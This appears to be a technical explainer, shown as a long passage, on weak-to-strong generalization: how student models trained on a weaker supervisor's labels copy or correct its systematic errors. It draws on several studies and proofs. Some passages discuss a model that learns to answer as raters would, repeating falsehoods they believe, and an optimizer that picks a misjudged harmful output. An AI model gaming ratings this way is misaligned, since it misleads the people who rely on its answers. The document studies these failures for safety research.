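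The critic argued that mislabelling something often, though not most of the time, is an error that can be described compactly, so if the claim were right, accuracy should fall noticeably as such mistakes become more frequent. The defender answered that a network trained in the usual way learns how often each label occurs. If 20% of the 1s are labelled 7, the network gives 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, and a test that counts only its top answer shows no drop in accuracy until 7 becomes more probable than 1. The critic objected that accuracy in one of the graphs fell well before that point.

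The formula explains both observations. The best-fitting rule doesn't change until the lead reaches zero. But the number of labels the student needs grows as the inverse square of the lead, so a student with a fixed supply of labels will start to make mistakes while the correct label is still ahead. The defender's answer also doesn't hold for a network that behaves as a sampler, which would label a fifth of the 1s as 7s.

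The critic later narrowed the claim, saying that labelling mistakes will make some things go meaningfully wrong and that the experiments show only that the problem isn't obviously lethal. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the digit experiments add little support for it.

The two also disagreed about Burns and colleagues' experiments, in which stronger students kept improving under the same weak supervisor. The defender made a rough calculation from their graphs for the language tasks:

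- The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student disagreed with it on about a tenth of those examples, which accounts for errors on 6% of all examples.
- The supervisor was wrong about 40% of the time. The student agreed with it on about 70% of those examples, which accounts for errors on another 28%.

On this reading, the student was wrong 34% of the time, and 28 of those points came from copying the supervisor.

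Another participant pointed out that this calculation counts too much as copying. Some examples are hard for both models, and when there are only two answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. Suppose a student trained on correct labels would still miss 40% of the examples that the supervisor gets wrong (a made-up figure). Then 16 of the 28 points would have been there anyway, and copying would account for 12. The right comparison is with a student trained on correct labels, as in the PGR. The same participant found a better reason for doubt in another experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which the student could easily predict the supervisor's errors and copied far more of them, as the example of the multiples of 5 would lead us to expect.

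For a large language model, the most worrying feature may be a model of the rater. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* discusses a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labelling videos. One predicts the label a person would give, and the other works out what is in the video in roughly the way a person's brain does. They agree on ordinary videos, but if a video shows only an offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first system might give that label while the second does not. The rule "answer as the rater would" includes every systematic error, so it fits the labels better than the truth does wherever raters are usually wrong, and equally well elsewhere. If most raters believe some falsehood, a student that learned the truth in earlier training still matches more labels by repeating the falsehood.

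A commenter writing in the pessimist's voice argues that training on internet text makes such a rule easier to learn, because the text contains so much about how people think and what persuades them. The optimist's side replies that the outcome depends on details of training, such as regularization and early stopping, and that only experiments can settle it. The formula supports the pessimist's view of which rule fits best with unlimited labels. It doesn't determine which rule a real network learns from a limited number, because a strong enough preference can outweigh the labels for a while, as it did for the student that counted the extra feature as 100 contradictions. Another participant expected early stopping to keep stronger students from getting worse under a fixed supervisor, but also expected their performance to level off. Even preventing the decline depends on the student learning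 the task faster than it learns the errors.

Yudkowsky's prediction that people would die also assumes that the system maximizes the ratings it has learned to predict. The formula averages over inputs that someone else selects, so a rare error has little effect on the result. But a system that searches for highly rated outputs selects its own inputs. Suppose raters score a thousand possible outputs from 0 to 10 and judge all but one of them correctly. The good outputs get at most 9, and the misjudged one is harmful but gets a 10 because it looks better than it is. A student that learns these scores exactly is right about 99.9% of the outputs, but a system that uses the student to find the highest-scoring output will choose the harmful one every time.

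## Testing which kind of errors a supervisor makes

A supervisor's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are random, but a student's agreement with its labels may. If the errors are random, nobody can predict which of the supervisor's future labels will be wrong, so a student's agreement with those labels can't exceed a limit that we can calculate from the supervisor's error rate. A student that exceeds the limit must have learned to predict some of the errors.

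### Predictable errors in a million labels

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*. They test the hypothesis of *class-conditional noise*, under which the chance of each wrong label depends only on the correct label, as it did in the digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues.

Suppose a share w_p of the inputs have the correct label p, and the supervisor writes q for them with probability M_pq. Even a student that knows the correct label of every new input can do no better than guess whichever label the supervisor most often gives to that class. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor's new labels at a rate of at least

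$$1-\sum_p w_p \max_q M_{pq}.$$

For random flips at 20%, this limit is 20%. The supervisor who uses the threshold 71 is right about every number up to 50 and wrong about 40% of the numbers above 50, so the limit is also 20%. But a student that has learned that threshold never disagrees with this supervisor, which class-conditional noise can't explain.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a collection of about a million clothing photographs with noisy labels in 14 categories. They trained a standard image network on half of the photographs and compared its answers with the labels on the other half. They used a smaller set of photographs that also have corrected labels to estimate that, if the noise were class-conditional, the network would disagree with at least 38.2% of the labels. It disagreed with only 16.1%. Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a rate this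 low is less than 10^−21250.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on the photograph. Their figures seem to support a stronger conclusion. No more than 61.8% of the labels are correct, but the network predicted about 84% of the labels it had never seen. So at least 22% of the labels must be errors that the network predicted, which is more than half of all the errors.

The 38.2% limit also holds for feature-dependent errors, as long as the most likely label for each photograph is the correct one. The best way to predict the labels would then be to always give the correct answer, and a student that did so would still disagree with at least 38.2% of them. The network disagreed with far fewer, so some of the errors must be systematic, meaning that the most likely label for some photographs is wrong.

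This reasoning assumes that each photograph has one correct category and that the corrected sample is typical of the whole collection. Near-identical photographs that share a wrong label could also distort the result, because one copy might be in the training set and the other in the test set.

A supervisor can pass the test without making random errors. For the supervisor who errs most often on the numbers from 41 to 60, the student that best predicts the labels is one that knows the true threshold, and it disagrees with exactly 20% of them, which is the limit. The result also depends on what the student can learn. With the supervisor who errs on multiples of 5, a student that can learn only thresholds disagrees with 19% of the labels. That is one percentage point below the limit, so it would take about 15,000 new labels to reject class-conditional noise at the usual 5% level.

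### Judgements of AI output

The evidence about people who judge AI output is less direct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* whether an answer's tone affects how well people notice its factual errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

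Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Compared with answers written without any instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

The noise rate η(x) for these labels seems to depend on how confident an answer sounds, which makes the errors feature-dependent. They are systematic only if crowdworkers usually misjudge some kind of answer, such as confident false ones, and a difference in noise rate between the two tones isn't enough to establish that. Extra crowdworkers wouldn't necessarily help. Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several judgements of each answer, and enough people shared the bias for it to remain.

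They also found that one judgement can influence another. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. Overall quality scores, which developers often use for training, had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This doesn't show that people liked answers for being assertive, since good answers may also seem more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

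Other errors depend on who does the rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, study *severity*, a tendency to give lower scores than other raters do, and *centrality*, a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. They use a model from educational testing in which

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k.$$

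Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity and τ_k describes how reluctant that rater is to move up to score k. If a typical rater is twice as likely to give an output a 5 as a 4, a rater who is one unit more severe is 0.74 times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4.

They fitted this model to scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the trained models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of those two models, so their severity had looked like a fault in its summaries. A rater's habits can become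 a feature-dependent error in this way whenever that rater scores more of one kind of input than another.

There are no correct scores to show which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a version that included the source as a factor from the data. Fitting the sources separately makes comparisons between them less reliable.

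The model can also detect only differences between raters. If we raise every rater's severity and every output's quality by the same amount, its predictions don't change. So it can identify one harsh rater, but not a bias that every rater shares. If all raters had the bias that Hosking and colleagues found and trusted assertive summaries too much, the model would count assertiveness as quality.

### Replacing the errors with random flips

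A more direct test keeps the error rate the same and changes only which labels are wrong:

1. Take inputs whose correct labels we know, have the supervisor label them, and count its mistakes.
2. Make a second set of labels for the same inputs by starting from the correct labels and flipping randomly chosen ones until the error rate matches the supervisor's.
3. Train one copy of the student on each set, with the same settings. Train another copy on the correct labels.
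4. On new inputs with known labels, compare the accuracy of the copies. Where the supervisor is wrong, also measure how often each copy gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose the task has two possible labels and the supervisor is 70% accurate. The copy trained on the supervisor's labels scores 72%, the copy trained on randomly flipped labels scores 88%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 90%. The PGR is 2/20, or 0.1, for the supervisor's labels and 18/20, or 0.9, for the randomly flipped labels. Both sets were 30% wrong, so the 16-point gap between those two copies must come from which examples were mislabeled.

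To tell from the agreement figures whether copying is the reason, we have to subtract the mistakes that student and supervisor would share anyway. If a student trained on correct labels repeats 25% of the supervisor's mistakes and a student trained on the supervisor's labels repeats 80%, the difference of 55 percentage points is the evidence of copying.

The test needs correct labels both to create the random flips and to score the students, but people mostly use weak supervisors when they don't have correct labels. They can run the test on tasks they can check and assume that the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes on tasks they can't. That assumption is doubtful if the tasks they can't check are harder, because human supervisors may make different mistakes once they can't follow the work.

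A good result with random flips is not, by itself, evidence about the real supervisor. The labels are made by flipping correct answers at random, and only the error rate comes from the supervisor. If a student learns well from labels with 40% random errors, we can't infer that it would learn well from a person who is wrong 40% of the time.

The outcome also applies only to the particular supervisor and student tested. As the example of the multiples of 5 showed, one student may copy errors that another can't represent, so a new student needs a new test.

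Chen and colleagues compared feature-dependent errors with uniformly random ones on images. To create the feature-dependent errors, they trained a network on correct labels and recorded the wrong class to which it gave the highest probability for each image, averaged over training. They then assigned those wrong labels to the images where that probability was highest. At the same error rate, networks fitted these labels more easily than uniformly random ones, and their best accuracy on correct test labels was much lower. On handwritten digits, accuracy began to fall very early in training, so early stopping could help little. This is a severe test because the errors are on the images that a network is most likely to misclassify.

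### What the performance gap recovered can show

Burns and colleagues used small language models as supervisors and larger models from the GPT-4 family as students. The supervisors first trained on correct labels, and the students then trained on the supervisors' answers to new examples. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
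| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the group could measure it. On four others, the supervisor and both versions of the student were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

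A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student, because the measure depends on what the student could have achieved with correct labels. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer models:

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller gap (ResNet-50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
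| Larger gap (ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The second student is more accurate but has the lower PGR. We also can't tell from a low PGR whether the student copied the supervisor's mistakes or failed to learn much from the labels.

The training curves give some evidence that the student copies its supervisor. With unlimited labels and ordinary training, the student should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and about 5 points on the chatbot preferences. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so Burns and colleagues don't count this as a valid training method.

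### Six kinds of errors at the same accuracy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues test how the kind of error matters. Their simplest experiment uses SciQ, a set of science questions. They kept a medium-sized model fixed and trained *linear probes* on it, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal features. The supervisor probe could use only the first k features and the student probe could use all of them, so the student could always reproduce the supervisor's answers by ignoring the rest.

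The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled 13,000 others. The student trained on those labels was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights. When they instead took the correct labels and flipped some of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than the labels it trained on.

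They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the answers of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as we would expect from the formula for disagreement rates.

Another experiment fine-tuned language models on labels with six different kinds of error. For each dataset, all six sets were as accurate as a small model's labels, but different examples were wrong:

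- the ones the small model actually got wrong;
- a random selection;
- the ones with the longest prompts;
- the ones with the shortest prompts;
- the ones about which the strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident;
- the ones that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

The PGR varied widely between these sets, and the training curves also differed. With the small model's own errors, the student usually improved at first and then began to learn them. It learned errors much faster when they were on the longest prompts, presumably because length is an easy feature to use. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training because the student didn't learn the errors at all.

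Burns and colleagues point out that it's easy to choose errors that give good results, such as random ones, but that we can learn little from these about how students will respond to human errors. More recently, Yang and colleagues compared wrong answers a model might give with ones it never would, and also found large differences at the same error rate.

In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. The student could match every label by repeating the supervisor's answer. The experiment compared ordinary training with training that added a *confidence loss*, a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels.

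| | Ordinary training | With confidence loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompts | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

These are average PGRs across tasks. The improvement almost disappeared, although the student had the same earlier training and the labels were no less accurate. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average PGR is small compared with its uncertainty. This setup is more extreme than most real ones, since a student doesn't usually see its supervisor's answer before giving its own. But it shows that a student with earlier knowledge of a task may still copy its supervisor's answer instead of using that knowledge, if copying is easier.

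### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

In the main language experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger models had more capacity to imitate the supervisor and trained on the same labels without early stopping. They suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for large pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

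Some of this trend would appear even if every student copied the supervisor's errors to the same degree, because a larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own that could match those errors. Comparing each student with a model of the same size trained on correct labels would separate the two effects.

Burns and colleagues also warn against assuming that the trend will continue when people supervise models more capable than themselves. A model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting people, but their students had no special practice predicting what a small language model would say. They think this difference may make their results look too good. The students may also have seen many of the tasks in some form during earlier training, which could make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

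EleutherAI concludes from its results that even if a student generalizes the way its developers want, they need something more reliable than the human labels it was trained on to verify that it has.

### Medical images, where random errors sometimes did worse

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) ran the matched test on medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and captions, which labelled images using short text descriptions. The students were smaller image networks trained on these labels and a varying number of expert labels. Other students trained on the same mixture, but with random errors in place of BiomedCLIP's.

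The measure was *AUC*, the probability that a student ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Images | Stated error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAM (tissue samples, cancer or not) | 27.2% | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.96 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin images, 8 diagnoses) | 20.5% | 0.59–0.74 | 0.78–0.81 |
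| NIH ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays, 15 labels) | 28.3% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ranges cover different numbers of expert labels. On the tissue samples and skin images, BiomedCLIP's errors did more harm than random ones at every number tested. PCAM is the clearest case because it has only two labels, which are equally common. BiomedCLIP's own AUC there was 0.84. Xu and colleagues tried six student networks with 8 to 89 million parameters, and when these trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels, with few expert labels, their best AUCs were little better, all between 0.841 and 0.865. However, these students aren't strong in the sense Burns and colleagues meant, because BiomedCLIP has 400 million parameters and far more medical training.

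On the skin images, part of the difference probably comes from the lack of detail in BiomedCLIP's labels. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an image looked malignant or benign, and Xu and colleagues used that judgement for all eight diagnoses. The randomly flipped labels started from the correct diagnoses, so they contained information BiomedCLIP's labels lacked.

BiomedCLIP's labels for the chest X-rays were just as coarse, since it only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal. They still gave better results than randomly wrong labels because most of the findings are rare. Suppose 2% of 5,000 patients have a certain condition. If we flip 28.3% of the labels at random, about 72 of the 100 real cases keep their positive label, but about 1,387 patients without the condition also get one. Fewer than 5% of the positive labels are then correct. A student with only a few thousand labels has trouble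 learning to detect the condition from so many false positives.

A patient with any of the conditions is more likely to look abnormal than a healthy patient, so BiomedCLIP's labels carry some information about nearly all of them. With 100 expert labels, the AUC for edema was 0.80 using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.59 using labels with random errors. For consolidation, another lung finding, the AUCs were 0.75 and 0.53.

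This reversal probably depends on the number of labels. The chest X-ray comparison used 5,000 labels with errors, while the tissue sample comparison used 50,000. Random flips don't change which patients are most likely to get a positive label, so with enough labels a student should learn the correct ranking for each condition. But it can't learn to tell one condition from another using labels that only mark X-rays as abnormal, however many it gets. So the advantage of BiomedCLIP's labels should shrink and eventually reverse as the number of labels grows.

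The error rates also match less closely than they appear to in the table. The 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate when judging whether an X-ray is abnormal. Xu and colleagues apply that judgment to 15 separate labels, and the error rate for any one label can be quite different. A stricter test would match the rates of false positives and false negatives separately for each label.

One of the 15 labels is "No Finding", which applies to about 54% of the X-rays. A score for how abnormal an X-ray looks ranks X-rays in the wrong order for this label, and students trained mainly on BiomedCLIP's labels reached an AUC of 0.28 on it, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The average over all 15 labels hid this problem. With 50 expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels raised the average AUC by up to 0.09, but no amount of them made the students better at recognizing a healthy patient.

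## Supplying the information that the labels lack

More labels from the same supervisor can't correct a systematic error, because they repeat it. A developer can instead choose a student that can't copy the error, pay for some clean labels, learn to predict when the supervisor is right, or add supervisors who make different mistakes. All four options need an assumption that can't be confirmed from the supervisor's labels, and all but the first also use new data.

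### A student that can't represent the errors

The student limited to thresholds ignored most of the errors on multiples of 5, because no threshold can produce them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a similar general result for tasks where the answer is a quantity and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. After training, the student's answers usually still differ from the supervisor's by some distance, called the *misfit*. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit if the student's class contains the truth and is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two rules in the class is also in the class. The class is convex if training changes only the last, linear layer of a network.

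Write f for the truth, g for the supervisor's answers and s for the rule in the class that is closest to g. The proof has four steps:

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the mixture s + t(f − s) is in the class, because both f and s are and the class is convex.
2. The squared distance from this mixture to the supervisor's answers is $\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] + 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]$.
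3. No rule in the class is closer to g than s is, so this can't be smaller than $\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]$. When t is tiny the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative.
4. At t = 1 the mixture is simply f. Dropping the middle term then gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}_{\text{supervisor's error}} \;\geq\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]}_{\text{student's error}}.$$

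Suppose the true answer is 10 for every number from 1 to 100, and the student has to give the same answer for all of them. A supervisor answers 15 for odd numbers and 11 for even ones, so its mean squared error is (25 + 1)/2 = 13. The student learns to answer 13, the average of the supervisor's answers. Its mean squared difference from those answers, the misfit, is 4, and its mean squared error against the true answer is 9. The student has removed the part of the error that varies between odd and even numbers but kept the average overestimate of 3.

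A more accurate supervisor doesn't always train a better student. A supervisor that is 3 too high on odd numbers and 3 too low on even ones has a mean squared error of 9, but its student makes no error. A supervisor that is 1 too high everywhere has a mean squared error of only 1, but its student copies all of it.

Thresholds are not a convex class, since the average of two different thresholds isn't a threshold. In an earlier example, the supervisor wrote 0 for every number from 70 to 90, which led the student to choose 91 as its threshold. The misfit was 19%, and the student was wrong on 40 numbers while the supervisor was wrong on only 21. Allowing averages of thresholds makes the class convex and lets the student give any answers between 0 and 1 that never fall as the numbers rise. The student then answers 0.475 for every number from 51 to 90. Its squared error is 0.110 and its misfit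 is 0.100, which add up to the supervisor's 0.21, as the theorem requires. But 0.475 rounds to 0, so the student still gets all 40 numbers wrong if the task needs a yes-or-no answer.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error when training classifiers. For model classes that aren't convex, they let the student combine k models, and the result then has an extra error term that shrinks as k grows. A lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee more correct answers either, for the same reason as with the 0.475.

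The misfit can be measured without clean labels, but using it to estimate the student's gain is risky. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the supervisor was a network with two layers and the student was one with eight. When both had first learned features from ten related tasks with 2,000 examples each, the student's gain was almost exactly its misfit. When the two networks swapped roles, the misfit almost exactly matched a loss instead. It also matched a loss when the networks kept their original roles but the earlier training was cut to five tasks with 250 examples each. A large misfit shows only that the student's predictions differ from part of what the labels contain. Those differences correct mistakes in the labels if the student's features suit the task, but otherwise they discard correct information.

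In one test on real data, eight small models each supervised a larger model that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The supervisor with the lowest error after subtracting the misfit produced the best student. However, every student's error was larger than its supervisor's error minus the misfit, so at least one of the theorem's conditions can't have held. Choosing a supervisor this way also requires correct labels, which are needed to calculate its error.

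Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove an upper limit on how much a student classifier can improve on its supervisor. The improvement is at most a constant times the square root of the student's disagreement with the supervisor, given by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). Training reduces this disagreement, so a student that has learned to match its supervisor closely can't be much better than it.

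### Making mistakes expensive to copy

A student that can represent an error may still not learn it if copying it would contradict correct labels elsewhere. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. It would wrongly label "it's incredible that anyone finished this film" positive, but it would correctly label a paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can't match the supervisor on both reviews.

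To make this precise, give every input some neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Among the inputs with a given correct label, let A be those the supervisor labels wrongly and B those it labels correctly. The *expansion* condition is that, for every large enough set U of inputs in B that a student could get right,

$$\Pr[\text{neighbour of } U \mid A] \;>\; c\,\Pr[U \mid B].$$

If c is close to 1 and a student is right about most of B, the inputs it gets right have neighbours all over A. If the student also gives neighbours the same label, it must be right about most of A too.

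Let α be the supervisor's error rate on these inputs, which must be below one half. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label and doesn't disagree with the supervisor too often, the theorem says

$$\text{student's error} \;\leq\; \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

With α = 20%, a disagreement rate of 20% and c = 0.8, the limit is 16%. Without expansion, we could only add the two rates, which gives a limit of 40%. The limit is higher for a student that sometimes labels neighbours differently, and a further version of the theorem covers students that are consistent only on most neighbours.

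Lang and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into lists of features.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error rate (worst of five runs) | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and made slightly more mistakes than the supervisor on positive ones, as one might expect from the theorem's limits of 5% and 37%. The student also did fairly well on the reviews the supervisor hadn't labelled, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. A student that only counts words could have matched every label without learning anything useful, by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible".

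Expansion also helps explain the earlier number examples. If a number's neighbours are the numbers next to it, each mislabelled multiple of 5 has neighbours that the supervisor labels correctly. The supervisor who uses the threshold 71 mislabels every number from 51 to 70, and most of those numbers have only mislabelled neighbours. A student can copy all of these errors without contradicting any correct label. Expansion therefore tends to fail when a supervisor misjudges an entire kind of input, which is when a remedy matters most.

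To test the condition, Lang and colleagues needed correct labels to identify the reviews that the supervisor had mislabelled, and they used GPT-4 to write some of the paraphrases. Finding the set of inputs with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest value they found. A worse set may exist.

A penalty on large weights can make errors expensive in a different way. In *ridge regression*, the penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the truth is exactly feature A, and a supervisor has learned to add 0.9 of feature A and 0.3 of an irrelevant feature B, where the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. With enough labels, a student that pays a penalty of λ on a feature divides the supervisor's weight on it by 1 + λ:

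| Student's penalty | Weight on A | Weight on B | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 on both | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 on B only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 on A only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

A penalty applied equally to every feature cannot help here, because it shrinks the truth along with the error. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this with many features and limited labels, and show that a student with an equal penalty can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty was below its best value. A student whose penalty is better matched to the target can beat even a supervisor with the best possible equal penalty. They suggest the match could come from a more suitable architecture or better pretraining.

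In the last row of the table, a penalty on the wrong features makes the student almost six times worse than its supervisor. The supervisor's labels don't show which feature to penalize.

In all these cases, the new information is the assumption that the truth is easier for this particular student to learn than the errors. The data from earlier training may have made this assumption true, but the weak labels don't confirm that it did. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tried depends on the same assumption, since it rewards the student for being confident in its own answers.

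### What a few clean labels can settle

Im and Grigas's result that some error is unavoidable does not cover students with clean samples. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out what information those samples must provide. Its theory assumes squared error and students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, such as a network in which only the last layer is trained.

Their main example has two possible worlds. Each input consists of three fair coin tosses u, z and v, which each take the value +1 or −1. Two supervisors give the answers

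$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The student can use u and z but not v, so if it trains on the first supervisor's labels, it learns 2u + z and drops the v term. The true rule is u/2 + v in world A and its negative, −u/2 − v, in world B.

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor 1's squared error | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
| Its student's squared error | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
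| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 when mixing both | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Dropping v does harm in world A, where supervisor 1 was right about v, but helps in world B, where the supervisor had v the wrong way round. The inputs, both supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical in the two worlds. This is another case of swapping truth and error. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so it can't be used to tell them apart either. Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because the truth includes v, which the student can't represent. A method without clean labels must therefore get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it has.

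What's missing is very little information, though. The supervisor's answer is the student's answer plus v, and expanding the squares gives

$$\text{gain} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f v],$$

where f is the truth. The average of f × v is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. If we already know that one of these two worlds is the real one, a single perfectly clean label is enough, because the truth has opposite signs in the two worlds for every input. If we don't know this, we can estimate the average from a sample. Suppose each clean label carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In world A, the average over 25 labels will give the correct sign for the gain about 99% of the time, and in world B it will almost never be wrong.

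The best mixture of supervisors depends on a different average, that of f × u, so someone can know for certain whether training a student helps without knowing which supervisor to trust more.

Li and Cai prove that the number of clean labels needed to choose a mixture grows with the number of supervisors, not with the number of the student's features. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected loss from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most (m − 1)v²/n, where v² here is a bound on the average squared size of the clean labels. Training the student on clean labels alone can take far more of them, because they must then determine all the features that matter for the task. The supervisors are most useful when clean labels are scarce and some mixture comes close to the truth. With enough clean labels, ignoring the supervisors is better.

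In simulations, Li and Cai counted how many clean labels were needed to get every gain sign in a list right 90% of the time. When all the decisions depended on the same missing quantity, about 100 labels were enough, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When each decision depended on a separate quantity, the number of labels rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

All of this assumes that the clean labels cover the inputs where the supervisor errs. If a supervisor is systematically wrong on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of including none of those inputs. It also assumes that any noise in the clean labels averages to zero for every input. If the experts who provide them trust confident answers too readily, as crowdworkers do, the clean labels contain the same systematic error and can't reveal it. Clean labels add new data, but using them to correct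 a supervisor still requires an assumption about the people who provide them. Li and Cai's experiments also all use synthetic data, and their theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

### Predicting when the supervisor is right

A supervisor's errors do less harm if someone can find them and remove them before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a filter to do this for supervisors that are language models:

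1. They have the supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. They train a small network to predict these marks from the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes its answer.
3. The supervisor then labels new questions from a different collection, and the filter scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

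The filter therefore needs clean labels, but these can come from a different set of questions. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on about 100,000 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. For competition mathematics, they trained it on an easier set of problems. For chess puzzles, the filter's training data came from the same source as the student's.

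| Task | Supervisor and its accuracy | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 43.1% | 73.8% (OLMo2 13B) | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 52.6% | 79.4% (Qwen3 14B) | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
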